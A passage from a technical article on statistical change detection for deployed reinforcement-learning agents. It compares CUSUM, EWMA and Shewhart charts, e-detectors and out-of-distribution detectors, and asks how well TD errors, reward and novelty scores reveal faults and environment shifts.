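| 8 | −1.3 | −1.05 | 5.2 (alarm) |

No single error comes near −3, so the Shewhart chart stays silent throughout. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average run lengths of the three charts for lasting shifts of different sizes:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
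|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

EWMA and CUSUM are almost interchangeable here. Both detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, while giving fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for a shift of three standard deviations, by less than one observation.

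Two refinements in the chapter suit a deployed agent. An operator who doubts that a repair worked can restart the process with both CUSUM totals at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, and reduces the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430. The other is a separate CUSUM for changes in spread, computed from the square root of |y|. It detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation after about 19 observations, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart with the same in-control ARL of 251. Running it beside the ordinary CUSUM produces more false alarms, with a combined in-control ARL of only about 163 if the two charts' false alarms rarely coincide.

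### Why the delay grows so slowly

If the errors are independent and we know their distribution both before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any chart with the same in-control ARL. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the observations that came before it. Gary Lorden proposed this criterion, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) credits Moustakides and Ritov with proving that CUSUM meets it exactly.

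The proof is long, but the reason for CUSUM's form is simple. For each new error, take the likelihood ratio: the probability density of the error after the change divided by its density before. For normal errors whose mean moves from 0 to d, the logarithm of this ratio is

dy − d²/2 = d(y − d/2)

CUSUM adds up these terms without the constant factor d, so the best allowance k is half the shift d that one wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives this rule as k = d/2.

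The average term is −d²/2 before the change and +d²/2 after it. The second number is the *information* per observation, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After a change, the sum climbs by d²/2 per step on average. Before it, chance rarely carries the sum high, because the probability that a likelihood ratio ever reaches A is at most 1/A. So a threshold near log A gives an ARL on the order of A, and the sum needs about

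log(ARL) / information

steps to climb to it. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) Polunchenko and Raghavan give this as the lower limit on the delay of any chart as the required ARL becomes very large.

At ordinary run lengths the formula is too pessimistic. For a half-standard-deviation shift and an ARL of 465 it predicts 49 steps, but the textbook CUSUM takes 38, even though its allowance suits a larger shift. A refinement by David Siegmund comes much closer. For a one-sided CUSUM with k = d/2, set x = d(h + 1.166). Then

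in-control ARL ≈ 2(eˣ − 1 − x)/d²

delay ≈ 2(e⁻ˣ − 1 + x)/d²

A two-sided chart has half that ARL. With d = 1 and h = 5, the formulas give an ARL of 469 and a delay of 10.3, close to the textbook's 465 and 10.4. The ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so raising the threshold can greatly reduce false alarms with little added delay.

### A thousand agents

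This matters because agents produce far more observations than most factories. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a production line where an average run length of 370 corresponds to about 12.3 hours of continuous work. Even there, standard charts would have caused far more stoppages than the factory could accept.

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 10,000 steps a day, giving 10 million observations, and each agent has its own chart. Three-sigma Shewhart charts would give about 27,000 false alarms a day, or one every three seconds. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a day would require an ARL of 10 million for each chart.

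For a half-standard-deviation shift, the information is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 per step. The simple formula gives CUSUM a delay of log(370)/0.125, or 47 steps, for an ARL of 370, and 129 steps for an ARL of 10 million. Siegmund's version gives about 29 and 110 steps. Under both formulas, reducing false alarms by a factor of 27,000 adds roughly 80 steps to the delay, which these agents take in under 12 minutes.

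With a Shewhart chart, making false alarms this rare delays true ones much more. An ARL of 10 million requires limits at about ±5.33, and an error with a mean of 0.5 passes the nearer limit about once in 1.4 million steps, so the delay is about 140 days.

CUSUM is slow to detect a tiny shift, because the information in each step falls with the square of the shift. For example, the mean of errors with a spread of 1 might move by only −0.01, as it does with γ = 0.99 when every true value falls by 1. A CUSUM tuned to this shift and held to one false alarm a day needs about 118,000 steps to detect it, or almost 12 days, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

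Pooling errors across agents helps if the same change affects every agent at once, as a faulty software update might. Averaging 1,000 independent errors from the same moment reduces the noise about 32-fold, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each agent's error becomes a shift of almost 16 standard deviations in the average, which any chart would show immediately. Agents that share a building or a network have partly correlated errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Pooling doesn't help when only one agent meets an unusual situation.

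The same problem of scale appears when a monitor classifies whole episodes. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad episodes and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 episodes, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real. Catching every bad episode would raise this only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in eleven of every twelve alarms will probably stop looking carefully.

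### Correlated errors

All of these run lengths assume independent observations, as *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) points out. Correlation in a real agent's TD errors usually comes from hidden state, a critic whose bias persists across neighbouring states, or errors that span several steps.

The effect of autocorrelation on false alarms depends on the chart and on how the operator measures the spread. *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) studies series in which each deviation from the mean equals φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. With φ = 0.6, the observations have 1.25 times the spread of the fresh noise. If an operator sets three-sigma limits from the fresh noise alone, the limits sit at only 2.4 standard deviations of the observations, so about one observation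 in 61 falls outside them. If the limits use the full spread of the observations, correlation lengthens a Shewhart chart's in-control ARL (the average number of observations before a false alarm) because extreme values come in clusters, but it also slows detection.

A CUSUM gets no such benefit, because it adds up the runs that correlation produces. Correlation multiplies the variance of a long sum by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 when φ = 0.5. Dividing the exponent in the ARL formula by this factor cuts the textbook chart's in-control ARL from 465 to roughly a few dozen. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) found numerically that correlation can significantly change the properties of both charts. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that EWMA charts detect shifts about as well when data are correlated, but this result concerns true alarms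 and doesn't rule out extra false ones.

The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that this restores the independent case exactly if φ is known and the change adds a constant to the fresh noise. But when the level of the whole series jumps, Larsen and colleagues explain, only the first error contains the full jump. Later errors contain a fraction 1 − φ of it, or one tenth when φ = 0.9, because the prediction has adapted to the new level. They propose testing every possible starting point for the change within a moving window. In simulations, their method detected changes about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM on the same errors and was more likely to identify when the change began, which would help an engineer who has to search an agent's logs.

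### Heavy tails and estimated baselines

TD errors are often far from normally distributed. Even if they follow a mildly heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, they fall more than three standard deviations from the mean with probability 0.0117. This cuts the ARL of a Shewhart chart from 370, its value for normal errors, to 85.

False alarms are much more frequent for agents with rare, large rewards. Suppose the parcel robot's recipient fails to answer once in 1,000 deliveries, purely by chance. An exact critic values the door at 9.99, so the error there is +0.01 after a handover and −9.99 after a failure. The standard deviation is 0.32, so each failure is almost 32 standard deviations from the mean. Under normal noise, a CUSUM tuned to a half-standard-deviation shift reaches an ARL of 10 million with h at about 28. A single chance failure passes that threshold,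 so the ARL is actually about 1,000 deliveries. An operator could cap each error before adding it to the chart, but would then need to recompute the baseline mean and the threshold for the capped errors.

The baseline is itself estimated from limited data. The textbook chapter simulates a standard factory baseline study of 25 small samples, and in a tenth of the runs the estimated spread is less than 90% of the true one. In those runs, three-sigma limits sit at 2.7 true standard deviations or less, and the ARL is at most 144. In another example, an operator with only 100 baseline observations who wants to be 90% sure of an ARL of 465 must raise the EWMA multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. The chapter reports that such wider limits add little delay to true alarms.

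Charts with very long run lengths are even more sensitive, because the error enters an exponent. If the estimated spread is 10% too low, the fleet's CUSUM charts produce about 12 false alarms a day instead of one. If the spread is right but the baseline mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations, a typical error for 400 independent observations, they produce about six. An operator who wants false alarms to be very rare therefore needs a long baseline run, and should count actual false alarms instead of trusting the calculated ARL.

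### A guaranteed run length without independence

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) presents a method that avoids most of these assumptions. For bounded observations, it requires only a limit on the mean of the next observation, given everything that has happened so far. The observations need not be normally distributed or independent, and their spread can vary. The zero-mean property of an exact critic's TD errors provides the required limit.

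The construction works like a series of bets. Suppose the errors always lie between −B and +B, and we want to detect a lasting fall. At each step, compute the factor

Lₜ = 1 − λδₜ/B

where the stake λ is between 0 and 1. (Shin and colleagues write the factor for observations between 0 and 1, and this is the same formula after rescaling.) A negative error makes the factor larger than 1 and a positive one makes it smaller, but it never falls below zero. Because the next error averages zero whatever the history, the factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

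Now imagine a pot that starts empty. At every step somebody adds one dollar, and then the whole pot rides on the next bet:

Mₜ = Lₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

Fair bets leave the expected pot equal to the number of dollars paid in. This holds at any fixed time, and also at any stopping time N, meaning a rule for when to stop that uses only past observations: the expected pot when play stops is at most the expected number of steps. Shin and colleagues call any nonnegative process with this property an *e-detector*. The alarm rule is to stop when the pot reaches A dollars. The guarantee then takes one line:

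A ≤ E[pot at the alarm] ≤ E[steps until the alarm]

The in-control ARL is therefore at least A for any noise within the bounds, however its spread varies from state to state. Setting the threshold requires no simulation or large-sample approximation.

With B = 10, λ = 0.5 and A = 10 million, one unanswered door multiplies the robot's pot by only 1.5, so a rare chance failure no longer sets off an alarm by itself, as it did with the CUSUM. If the recipient has left for good, 40 failures in a row raise even a one-dollar pot above the threshold.

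The best stake depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand. The monitor can instead run many stakes in parallel and average the pots, because an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues ran 190 of them on the point margins of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, with a threshold that guaranteed an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or 12 seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This example illustrates the method but is a weak test of it, because it covers one series with a change everyone already knew about.

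The simulation is more informative about speed. It changed the success probability of a coin flip from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM given both probabilities had a worst average delay of 91 flips. The e-detector was given only a range for the new probability, 0.51 to 0.99, yet its delay was competitive with CUSUM's, and shorter when the change came late. A standard method that estimates the new probability as it runs took up to 124 flips.

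Wide bounds can make the detector much slower. If B is ten times the spread of the errors, even the largest permitted stake is too small for a half-standard-deviation shift, and the delay for A = 10 million is about 365 steps, compared with 129 for CUSUM by the same simple formula. But when the monitor bets on a fall, only the largest possible positive error limits the stake, so the monitor can bet more if results can fall far below the predictions but rise only slightly above them. Shin and colleagues also list versions for errors without fixed bounds, including heavy-tailed errors and data in which an adversary has corrupted a small fraction.

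The pot is awkward for agents whose errors are almost always zero. If every factor is 1, the pot grows by exactly a dollar per step and sets off an alarm at step A. That satisfies the guarantee, but 1,000 such agents started together would all give their false alarm at the same moment. A CUSUM-style variant, Mₜ = Lₜ max(Mₜ₋₁, 1), avoids this but takes longer to raise an alarm at the same threshold.

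### What critic bias does to the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the errors averaging zero when nothing is wrong. If the critic overestimates every value by 1 and γ = 0.99, they average −0.01 instead. The bets are then slightly favourable, and the proof fails at its first step. With a spread of 1 and B = 10, a stake of 0.1 makes the pot grow by about 0.005% per step, after allowing for noise. Because a new dollar is also added at every step, the pot reaches 10 million dollars after about 110,000 steps, or 11 days. Across the fleet of 1,000 agents, this would mean about 90 false alarms a day instead of one. The detector cannot distinguish a permanent bias from a real change of the same size.

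Engineers can restore the guarantee by leaving a margin. If they are confident that the in-control mean error never falls below −ε, they can use the factor

Lₜ = 1 − λ(δₜ + ε)/(B + ε)

which averages at most 1 again. The cost is that the detector ignores any change that leaves the mean error above −ε.

The margin has to cover the expected error at *every* step, given the history, not just the average over a baseline run. In the example of the recipient's hidden holidays, the expected error after Monday's unanswered door is −8, and a margin of 8 would leave almost nothing to detect. E-detectors can handle noise whose size depends on earlier steps, but not errors whose *mean* is predictable from them.

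### When the baseline is unknown

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no specified baseline and no knowledge of the distribution after the change or the direction of the shift. For every candidate distribution, the monitor calculates how strongly the data contradict the claim that this distribution held all along. It raises an alarm only when the smallest result reaches A, which means that no single unchanging distribution explains the data well. A constant critic bias is not a problem, because some candidate has the biased mean.

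The method needs a stretch of normal operation for comparison, because if the agent is already misbehaving when monitoring starts, the data look like an unchanging process. The main results assume independent observations from one distribution, with an extension to a simple two-state Markov chain. The method therefore lacks much of the freedom from such assumptions that made e-detectors attractive for single TD errors.

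Saha and Ramdas also give a more practical form of the false-alarm guarantee, which is that the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. With A = 10 million, an agent that takes 10,000 steps on its first day has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that day. They can also limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm, but the delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

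*Conformal test martingales*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, also work without a known baseline. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. The monitor ranks each new observation among the earlier ones. While the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely (with ties broken at random), so a gambler who bets on high or low ranks makes no profit on average. Winnings that keep growing are evidence of a change. Shin and colleagues show that these bets can be used in an e-detector, which gives them the same guaranteed ARL.

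Whole episodes suit this test better than single TD errors. Even with a perfect critic, TD errors aren't exchangeable, because the robot always passes the lobby before the door and the two places have different amounts of noise. If deliveries are independent and their mix doesn't change, the differences between each delivery's return and the critic's opening prediction are exchangeable, however biased the critic is. But the monitor then gets one observation per delivery instead of one per step, and a harmless run of unusual addresses can set it off.

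## Does surprise reveal that the environment has changed?

Whether TD errors reveal a distribution shift depends on what has shifted. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) breaks each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components, any of which can change. The table applies these components to the parcel robot and shows how the signed TD errors should respond to each change if the critic is frozen and exact.

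| Component | Example | Signed TD errors |
|---|---|---|
| Where episodes start | More deliveries start in the corridor instead of the depot | Mean stays at zero |
| What the agent observes | A position sensor reports the corridor when the robot is in the lobby | Errors appear, but cancel if the robot still delivers |
| How the policy's choices become actions | A wheel motor sticks | Mean falls if the resulting actions are worse |
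| How the environment responds | A new carpet slows the wheels | Mean falls if the robot ends up in less valuable states |
| The reward | A handover earns 5 instead of 10 | Mean falls by 5 at the door |

The sensor fault differs from the other cases because the critic reads the same faulty sensor as the actor. As the robot enters the lobby, the critic's prediction stays at 8.1 when it should rise to 9, so the error is 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. At the next step the prediction jumps to 10, and the error is 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = +0.9. The two errors cancel after discounting (−0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0) because the delivery itself goes as expected. A chart of squared errors would show the fault, while a signed average would hardly move.

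The taxonomy also separates changes that happen between training and deployment from changes that happen during use. This distinction affects which baseline a monitor needs. To detect a gap between the simulator and the real building, an operator has to record the baseline in the simulator.

Wibowo and colleagues warn that a method's success against one type of change is weak evidence that it will work against the others. They also leave open how to tell from the data which component has changed.

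### Detecting that the world looks different

Most detectors of distribution shift model what the agent normally observes, or how the environment normally responds to its actions, and score departures from that model. They don't use reward or value. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a frozen agent that lands a spacecraft in the simulator LunarLander. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which chooses actions by predicting the return of each one (its Q-value). Its value errors could therefore have been used for detection, but none of the eight detectors is based on them.

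The agent observes eight numbers (its position, velocity, tilt and rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground) and picks one of four engine commands. Its average return was about 230, which counts as solving the task. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine faults. A flight lasted at most 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

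Five of the faults were added to recordings of normal flights: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden jump in the level and spread of all readings, and readings that arrive up to ten steps late. The agent never received these faulty readings, so it flew and earned reward exactly as before. A detector that used only reward would therefore perform at chance on these five faults, which are more than half of the total.

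The other four faults acted on the simulator while the agent was flying. The first made an engine command stick. The second enlarged every movement of the lander, up to 2.5 times at full severity. The third applied this enlargement only when the main engine fired, and the fourth built it up gradually over 200 steps.

Detector scores can drift during a normal flight, since a lander behaves differently near the ground than high above it. If researchers compare late, faulty steps with early, normal ones, a detector can score well just by distinguishing late from early. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight from the same random seed. This matching lowered the AUROC of one detector, which looks for trajectories that diverge from each other, from 0.901 to 0.539. A chart of TD errors would need the same precaution,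 because a CUSUM total starts at zero and tends to be higher later in an episode.

These are the averages over all nine faults:

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay in steps | False positives when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38.4% |
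| Density estimate | Rarity of the data | 0.730 | 163.1 | 60.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread between several predictive models | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64.2% |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the data | 0.705 | 130.3 | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74.3% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Growing distance between trajectories | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74.2% |
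| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation of one statistic | 0.495 | 145.5 | 80.6% |

The dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each network draws several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest of them. This detector ranked faulty steps above normal ones better than any other, but it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile instead, so the delays were not measured at equal false-alarm rates.

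Short delays can be misleading too. When the simulator enlarged movements only while the main engine fired, CUSUM gave the earliest alarm, after 146 steps. But its AUROC on that fault was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so the early alarms were probably luck. The dynamics model had the best AUROC, 0.636, but never raised an alarm.

Some faults were much harder to detect than others. The best detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 for four of the five recorded faults, but only 0.697 for late readings. Among the live faults, the best results were 0.927 for enlarged movements, 0.919 for the stuck engine command and 0.869 for the gradual version. With the dynamics model, AUROC for enlarged movements rose with severity, from 0.608 at the lowest level tested to 0.927 at the highest.

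Value-prediction surprise would normally use a CUSUM chart, but CUSUM's poor average of 0.495 is very little evidence about how a two-sided chart of TD errors would perform. A CUSUM can only be as good as the statistic it accumulates, and Mittag and colleagues do not specify which one they used for LunarLander. They list a state residual, a reward residual, the loss of a transition model and the deviation of a feature as options. Their chart was also one-sided, at least in the form they give, so it would miss any fault that lowers the chosen statistic.

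Earlier work had shown how much the choice of statistic matters. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with random noise in their observations. At a random moment, the noise became correlated from one step to the next, or over two steps, without becoming larger. The state-of-the-art dynamics model at the time did little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59. A detector that calculates time-series statistics from the last ten observations scored 0.71 to 0.99 on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot.

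The researchers then fed both scores into CUSUM charts, with thresholds set to give a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. On the same two tasks, the chart of time-series scores raised an alarm after 8 to 43 steps on average, and the chart of dynamics-model errors after 79 to 199. The dynamics model was faster on severe, more conventional faults in Cartpole, such as a strong constant force. It took 1 to 3 steps, while the time-series detector took 50 to 200. Two statistical change-point detectors designed for streams with many variables did worse than either on the robot-arm task Reacher. Their AUROC was about 0.51, and they nearly always raised an alarm in the first few steps of an episode.

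More recent methods use *world models*, which some agents learn so that they can plan or practise in imagined situations. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derived an alarm rule that has no threshold to tune. The world model estimates the current situation from the history so far and the latest image. The rule asks how far this full estimate departs from three poorer ones, which use only the history, only the image, or neither. Call these distances D(history), D(image) and D(neither), each measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The alarm goes off when

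D(history) > D(neither) − D(image)

In familiar conditions, the history predicts the new image well, so the left side is small. After a change, the history predicts the image badly, which raises the left side. The model also interprets the image less well, which lowers the right side.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their rule with RIQN, a 2021 method that predicts each feature of the observation and runs a CUSUM on the errors. RIQN's false-positive rate averaged 27.5% on simulated robots and 30.8% on Atari games, even after they tuned it for each environment, while their rule's rate stayed at or below 1%. RIQN often detected changes sooner on the robot tasks. In one version of Cartpole, its average delays were 2 to 6 steps, compared with 3 to 52 for their rule, but its false-positive rate reached 68%.

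### Detecting that reward has fallen

The well-tested method most similar to value-prediction surprise monitors reward directly. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) designed it for frozen agents whose environment may get worse. It needs no access to the agent's observations, policy or critic.

The method treats the rewards from one episode of T steps as a single list, X. From a reference set of normal episodes, the operator estimates the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each step's reward and the covariances between steps. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards,

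1ᵀΣ⁻¹X

where 1 stands for a list of ones. An unusually low sum triggers the alarm. If the rewards at different steps are independent, each weight is one divided by that step's variance, so noisy steps count for little. Greenberg and Mannor prove that the test is optimal when rewards are normally distributed and the change lowers all of them by the same amount: no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects such a change more often.

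Suppose the two rewards in a two-step episode have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is √(1 + 100), or about 10, so the shift is only about 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum multiplies the noisier reward by 1/100, so it falls by 1.01 with a standard deviation of about 1, a shift of about one standard deviation. An operator who used plain sums would therefore need about 25 times as many episodes to collect the same evidence. In Pendulum, one of the tasks in the study, the variance differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude.

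Rewards within an episode depend on each other, so the textbook formulas for false alarms don't apply. Greenberg and Mannor instead draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, join them into a sequence, and run the test on it. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold that would have caused a false alarm in 5% of the sequences. Keeping episodes whole preserves the dependence within them. The same procedure could set the threshold for a CUSUM of TD errors, which are also correlated, as long as the episodes are independent of each other.

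Tests of the method used Pendulum and two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes per task. (For HalfCheetah, 300 would have worked reasonably well.) The target was a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 episodes, or 50 for HalfCheetah, and the measured rates were close. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the HalfCheetah target means one false alarm in about 975 episodes, or nearly a million steps.

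When the researchers raised the penalty for using the motors, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test of average reward, a standard CUSUM and Hotelling's test (which checks for a change in several averages at once) detected it far less often. In Pendulum, the average-reward test missed the change even when the penalty had tripled. The CUSUM also failed there, even though it had a relevant signal, because it didn't account for how the noise in the rewards varied within the episode. A TD-error chart without standardization could fail in the same way.

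The weighting can make the test's result disagree with the change in average reward. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, average reward rose, but the test raised an alarm because rewards fell at the heavily weighted steps. With a longer pole, rewards fell overall but rose slightly at the steps with the most weight, and the test did badly. Running one of the new tests in parallel with the average-reward test and Hotelling's test worked reasonably well in every scenario. Standardized TD errors are weighted in a similar way and should have the same problem, so an operator who uses them should also keep a plain signed chart running.

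This test subtracts the normal average at each step, which is like using a value function that depends only on the time step. That accounts for the usual course of an episode, but a critic could also account for the particular episode's circumstances, such as a distant address. Greenberg and Mannor trained their agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, so they had critics, but none of their tests used one. The size of the benefit is therefore unknown.

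Another approach tests whether the value function itself has changed. Li and colleagues estimate the *optimal* Q-function, which gives the return of each action if the agent then acts as well as possible, and use CUSUM-type statistics to check whether it stayed constant over a stretch of recorded data. The test does not flag changes in the mix of states. It also does not flag changes in the policy that collected the data, because the optimal Q-function does not depend on that policy. It can detect both gradual and abrupt changes in the Q-function. As data accumulate, its false-alarm probability stays at the chosen level.

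Li and colleagues applied their method to a study that sent activity tips to the phones of medical interns. Such messages can lose their effect as people get used to them, so the environment's response to the same action changes. Learning a policy from the most recent stable period yielded about 100 extra steps a day per person in some medical specialties. The method is designed for analysing records before retraining and would not work as a live alarm in its present form. By design, it also does not detect faults in the agent's own policy, which a safety monitor should catch.

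### What value predictions do in unfamiliar states

A critic's estimates can reveal an unfamiliar situation even without a reward to compare them with. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained networks with ten outputs that all estimate the same Q-value. Training brings the ten estimates closer together in familiar situations, but they tend to differ elsewhere, so their variance can serve as an alarm score. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier version of this work as the first practical method for the problem.

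Sedlmeier and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement in a gridworld with two rooms and in a version of LunarLander with a movable landing pad. After training, they moved the start and goal positions or the pad without changing the environment's rules. Disagreement can in principle detect such a shift, while an exact critic's signed errors would miss it. They measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar situations that are flagged). The ensembles' F1 scores ranged from 0.674 to 0.958 in the gridworld and reached 0.903 in LunarLander, and they generally rose with the size of the shift.

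A version that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network failed, with F1 as low as 0.020. In the successful version, disagreement also rose as the agent's return fell, which suggests that it tracked harm to some extent. The false-alarm rate was probably high, though, because the threshold was one standard deviation above the average uncertainty on training data. If the uncertainties are normally distributed, 16% of familiar situations exceed that threshold. Some later detectors, including the ensemble-disagreement detector in OOD-RL-Bench, apply the same idea to predictions of the next state instead of value.

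Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) found in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* that the level of the prediction is informative too. They had one trained agent control a simulated robot, then another take over mid-run. The environment had not changed, and the first agent was doing well at the handover. But each agent had learned its own way of balancing, so the second started from an unfamiliar posture. In Humanoid, agents trained with PPO failed after 81.6% of handovers from other PPO agents, compared with 3.9% in ordinary tests. For soft actor-critic (SAC), another common training method, the failure rate after handovers was 38%.

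Lan and colleagues recorded the SAC agents' Q-values at the moment of taking over from another SAC agent:

| Robot | On the agent's own runs | After a handover, agent succeeds | After a handover, agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

On all three robots, the critic's predictions were lower before failures than before successes, so they gave some warning of failure. But in Humanoid and Walker2d, they were also much too low before successes. The Humanoid agents that kept their balance earned about as much reward as the agents they had replaced, although the critic had predicted only about half the usual value.

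This is a serious problem for the claim that value-prediction surprise is unaffected by harmless novelty. Suppose a shove puts the Humanoid robot into one of these postures, and it recovers fully. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step into the posture has a TD error of roughly 0.99 × 305 − 590, or −288 before adding that step's small reward. Positive errors follow as the robot does better than the critic predicted, and over a whole episode they would offset most of the negative error. But a CUSUM that updates at every step would probably raise an alarm long before then. This can happen even if the critic is wrong only about postures it has rarely encountered.

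Surprise has the opposite weakness in the states before failure. The critic had already lowered its prediction to about a sixth of the usual value, so the fall might cause little further surprise. A monitor that starts after the handover and charts only TD errors could miss the fall. Charting the predicted value alongside the errors would work better.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

Novelty detectors can also raise false alarms on harmless shifts, as an experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues shows. Their agent had to pass through a door in a small gridworld to reach a goal. After training, they disabled the goal and counted only the steps in which the agent interacted with it as novel. Their alarm rule was accurate only 49% of the time, and it flagged ordinary views the agent could have had during training but never did, because it always took the same route. When they trained the agent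 from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%.

A TD error would be large at the disabled goal, where the critic predicts a reward and none arrives. It would be small at the unfamiliar views if the critic's predictions stay accurate there, but the relay experiments suggest that they may not. Wider training helps both kinds of monitor because it leaves fewer harmless situations that the models weren't trained on.

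*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) monitors both novelty and reward on the same robots. At each step, the agent's world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. The *observation residual* is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual observations, and the *reward residual* is the same for rewards. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its running average, the agent starts retraining itself.

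In simulation, the researchers weakened a random joint of a two-legged walker and slowed the actuators in one hind leg of a four-legged robot. The monitor started retraining in both cases, and most runs recovered within minutes of simulated time. The researchers also tested a real one-tenth-scale car that had learned to drive in a simulator. When it moved to the real track, the observation residual rose immediately, and reward dropped soon after as the car drove jerkily and crashed. Once the car had adapted, they put socks on its rear wheels to make them slip. Reward fell by about 20% and the error in predicting the car's rotation jumped, but the observation residual stayed low because it was averaged over all the variables.

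With the socks, a harmful change showed clearly in reward but hardly at all in the overall novelty score. A better novelty score, with a separate chart for each variable, would probably have caught it. Even a better score would miss some changes in reward. When Greenberg and Mannor raised the motor cost, a frozen agent's movements stayed exactly the same, so no model of observations or dynamics could have detected the change. By contrast, the faults that Mittag and colleagues added to recordings changed the observations but not the reward.

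Domberg and Schildbach give no false-alarm rate or measured detection delay. By the textbook figure, a three-sigma chart averages 370 steps between false alarms, which at the car's 20 steps per second would mean one about every 18 seconds. The real rate may differ considerably, because each residual averages over 15 steps and neighbouring residuals overlap. The running average can also absorb a slow change into the baseline before the change reaches the threshold, so the chart could miss it.

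They did record the critic's training loss, which measures its errors, but used it only to judge when retraining had finished. In the four-legged robot, this loss stayed high throughout retraining and began to fall only after the policy and world model had settled. This is weak evidence that value errors persist after a shift, because the policy and the critic were both changing at the time.

The main drawback of relying on reward is delay. When rewards are rare, an agent may take many actions before anything looks wrong, and by then it may be too late to recover. Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected reward-based detection for this reason. In one of their tests, lava appears in a gridworld where the agent has never encountered it, and their rule raised the alarm after 0.11 steps on average. A critic with no experience of lava has no basis for predicting a lower value near it, so a large TD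 error might come only once the agent had stepped in.

Value predictions give earlier warning than reward only when the change in the environment leads the agent into a kind of danger it met in training. If a car crashed often in training, for example, its critic should predict less and less reward as the car slides towards a wall, making the TD errors negative before the impact.

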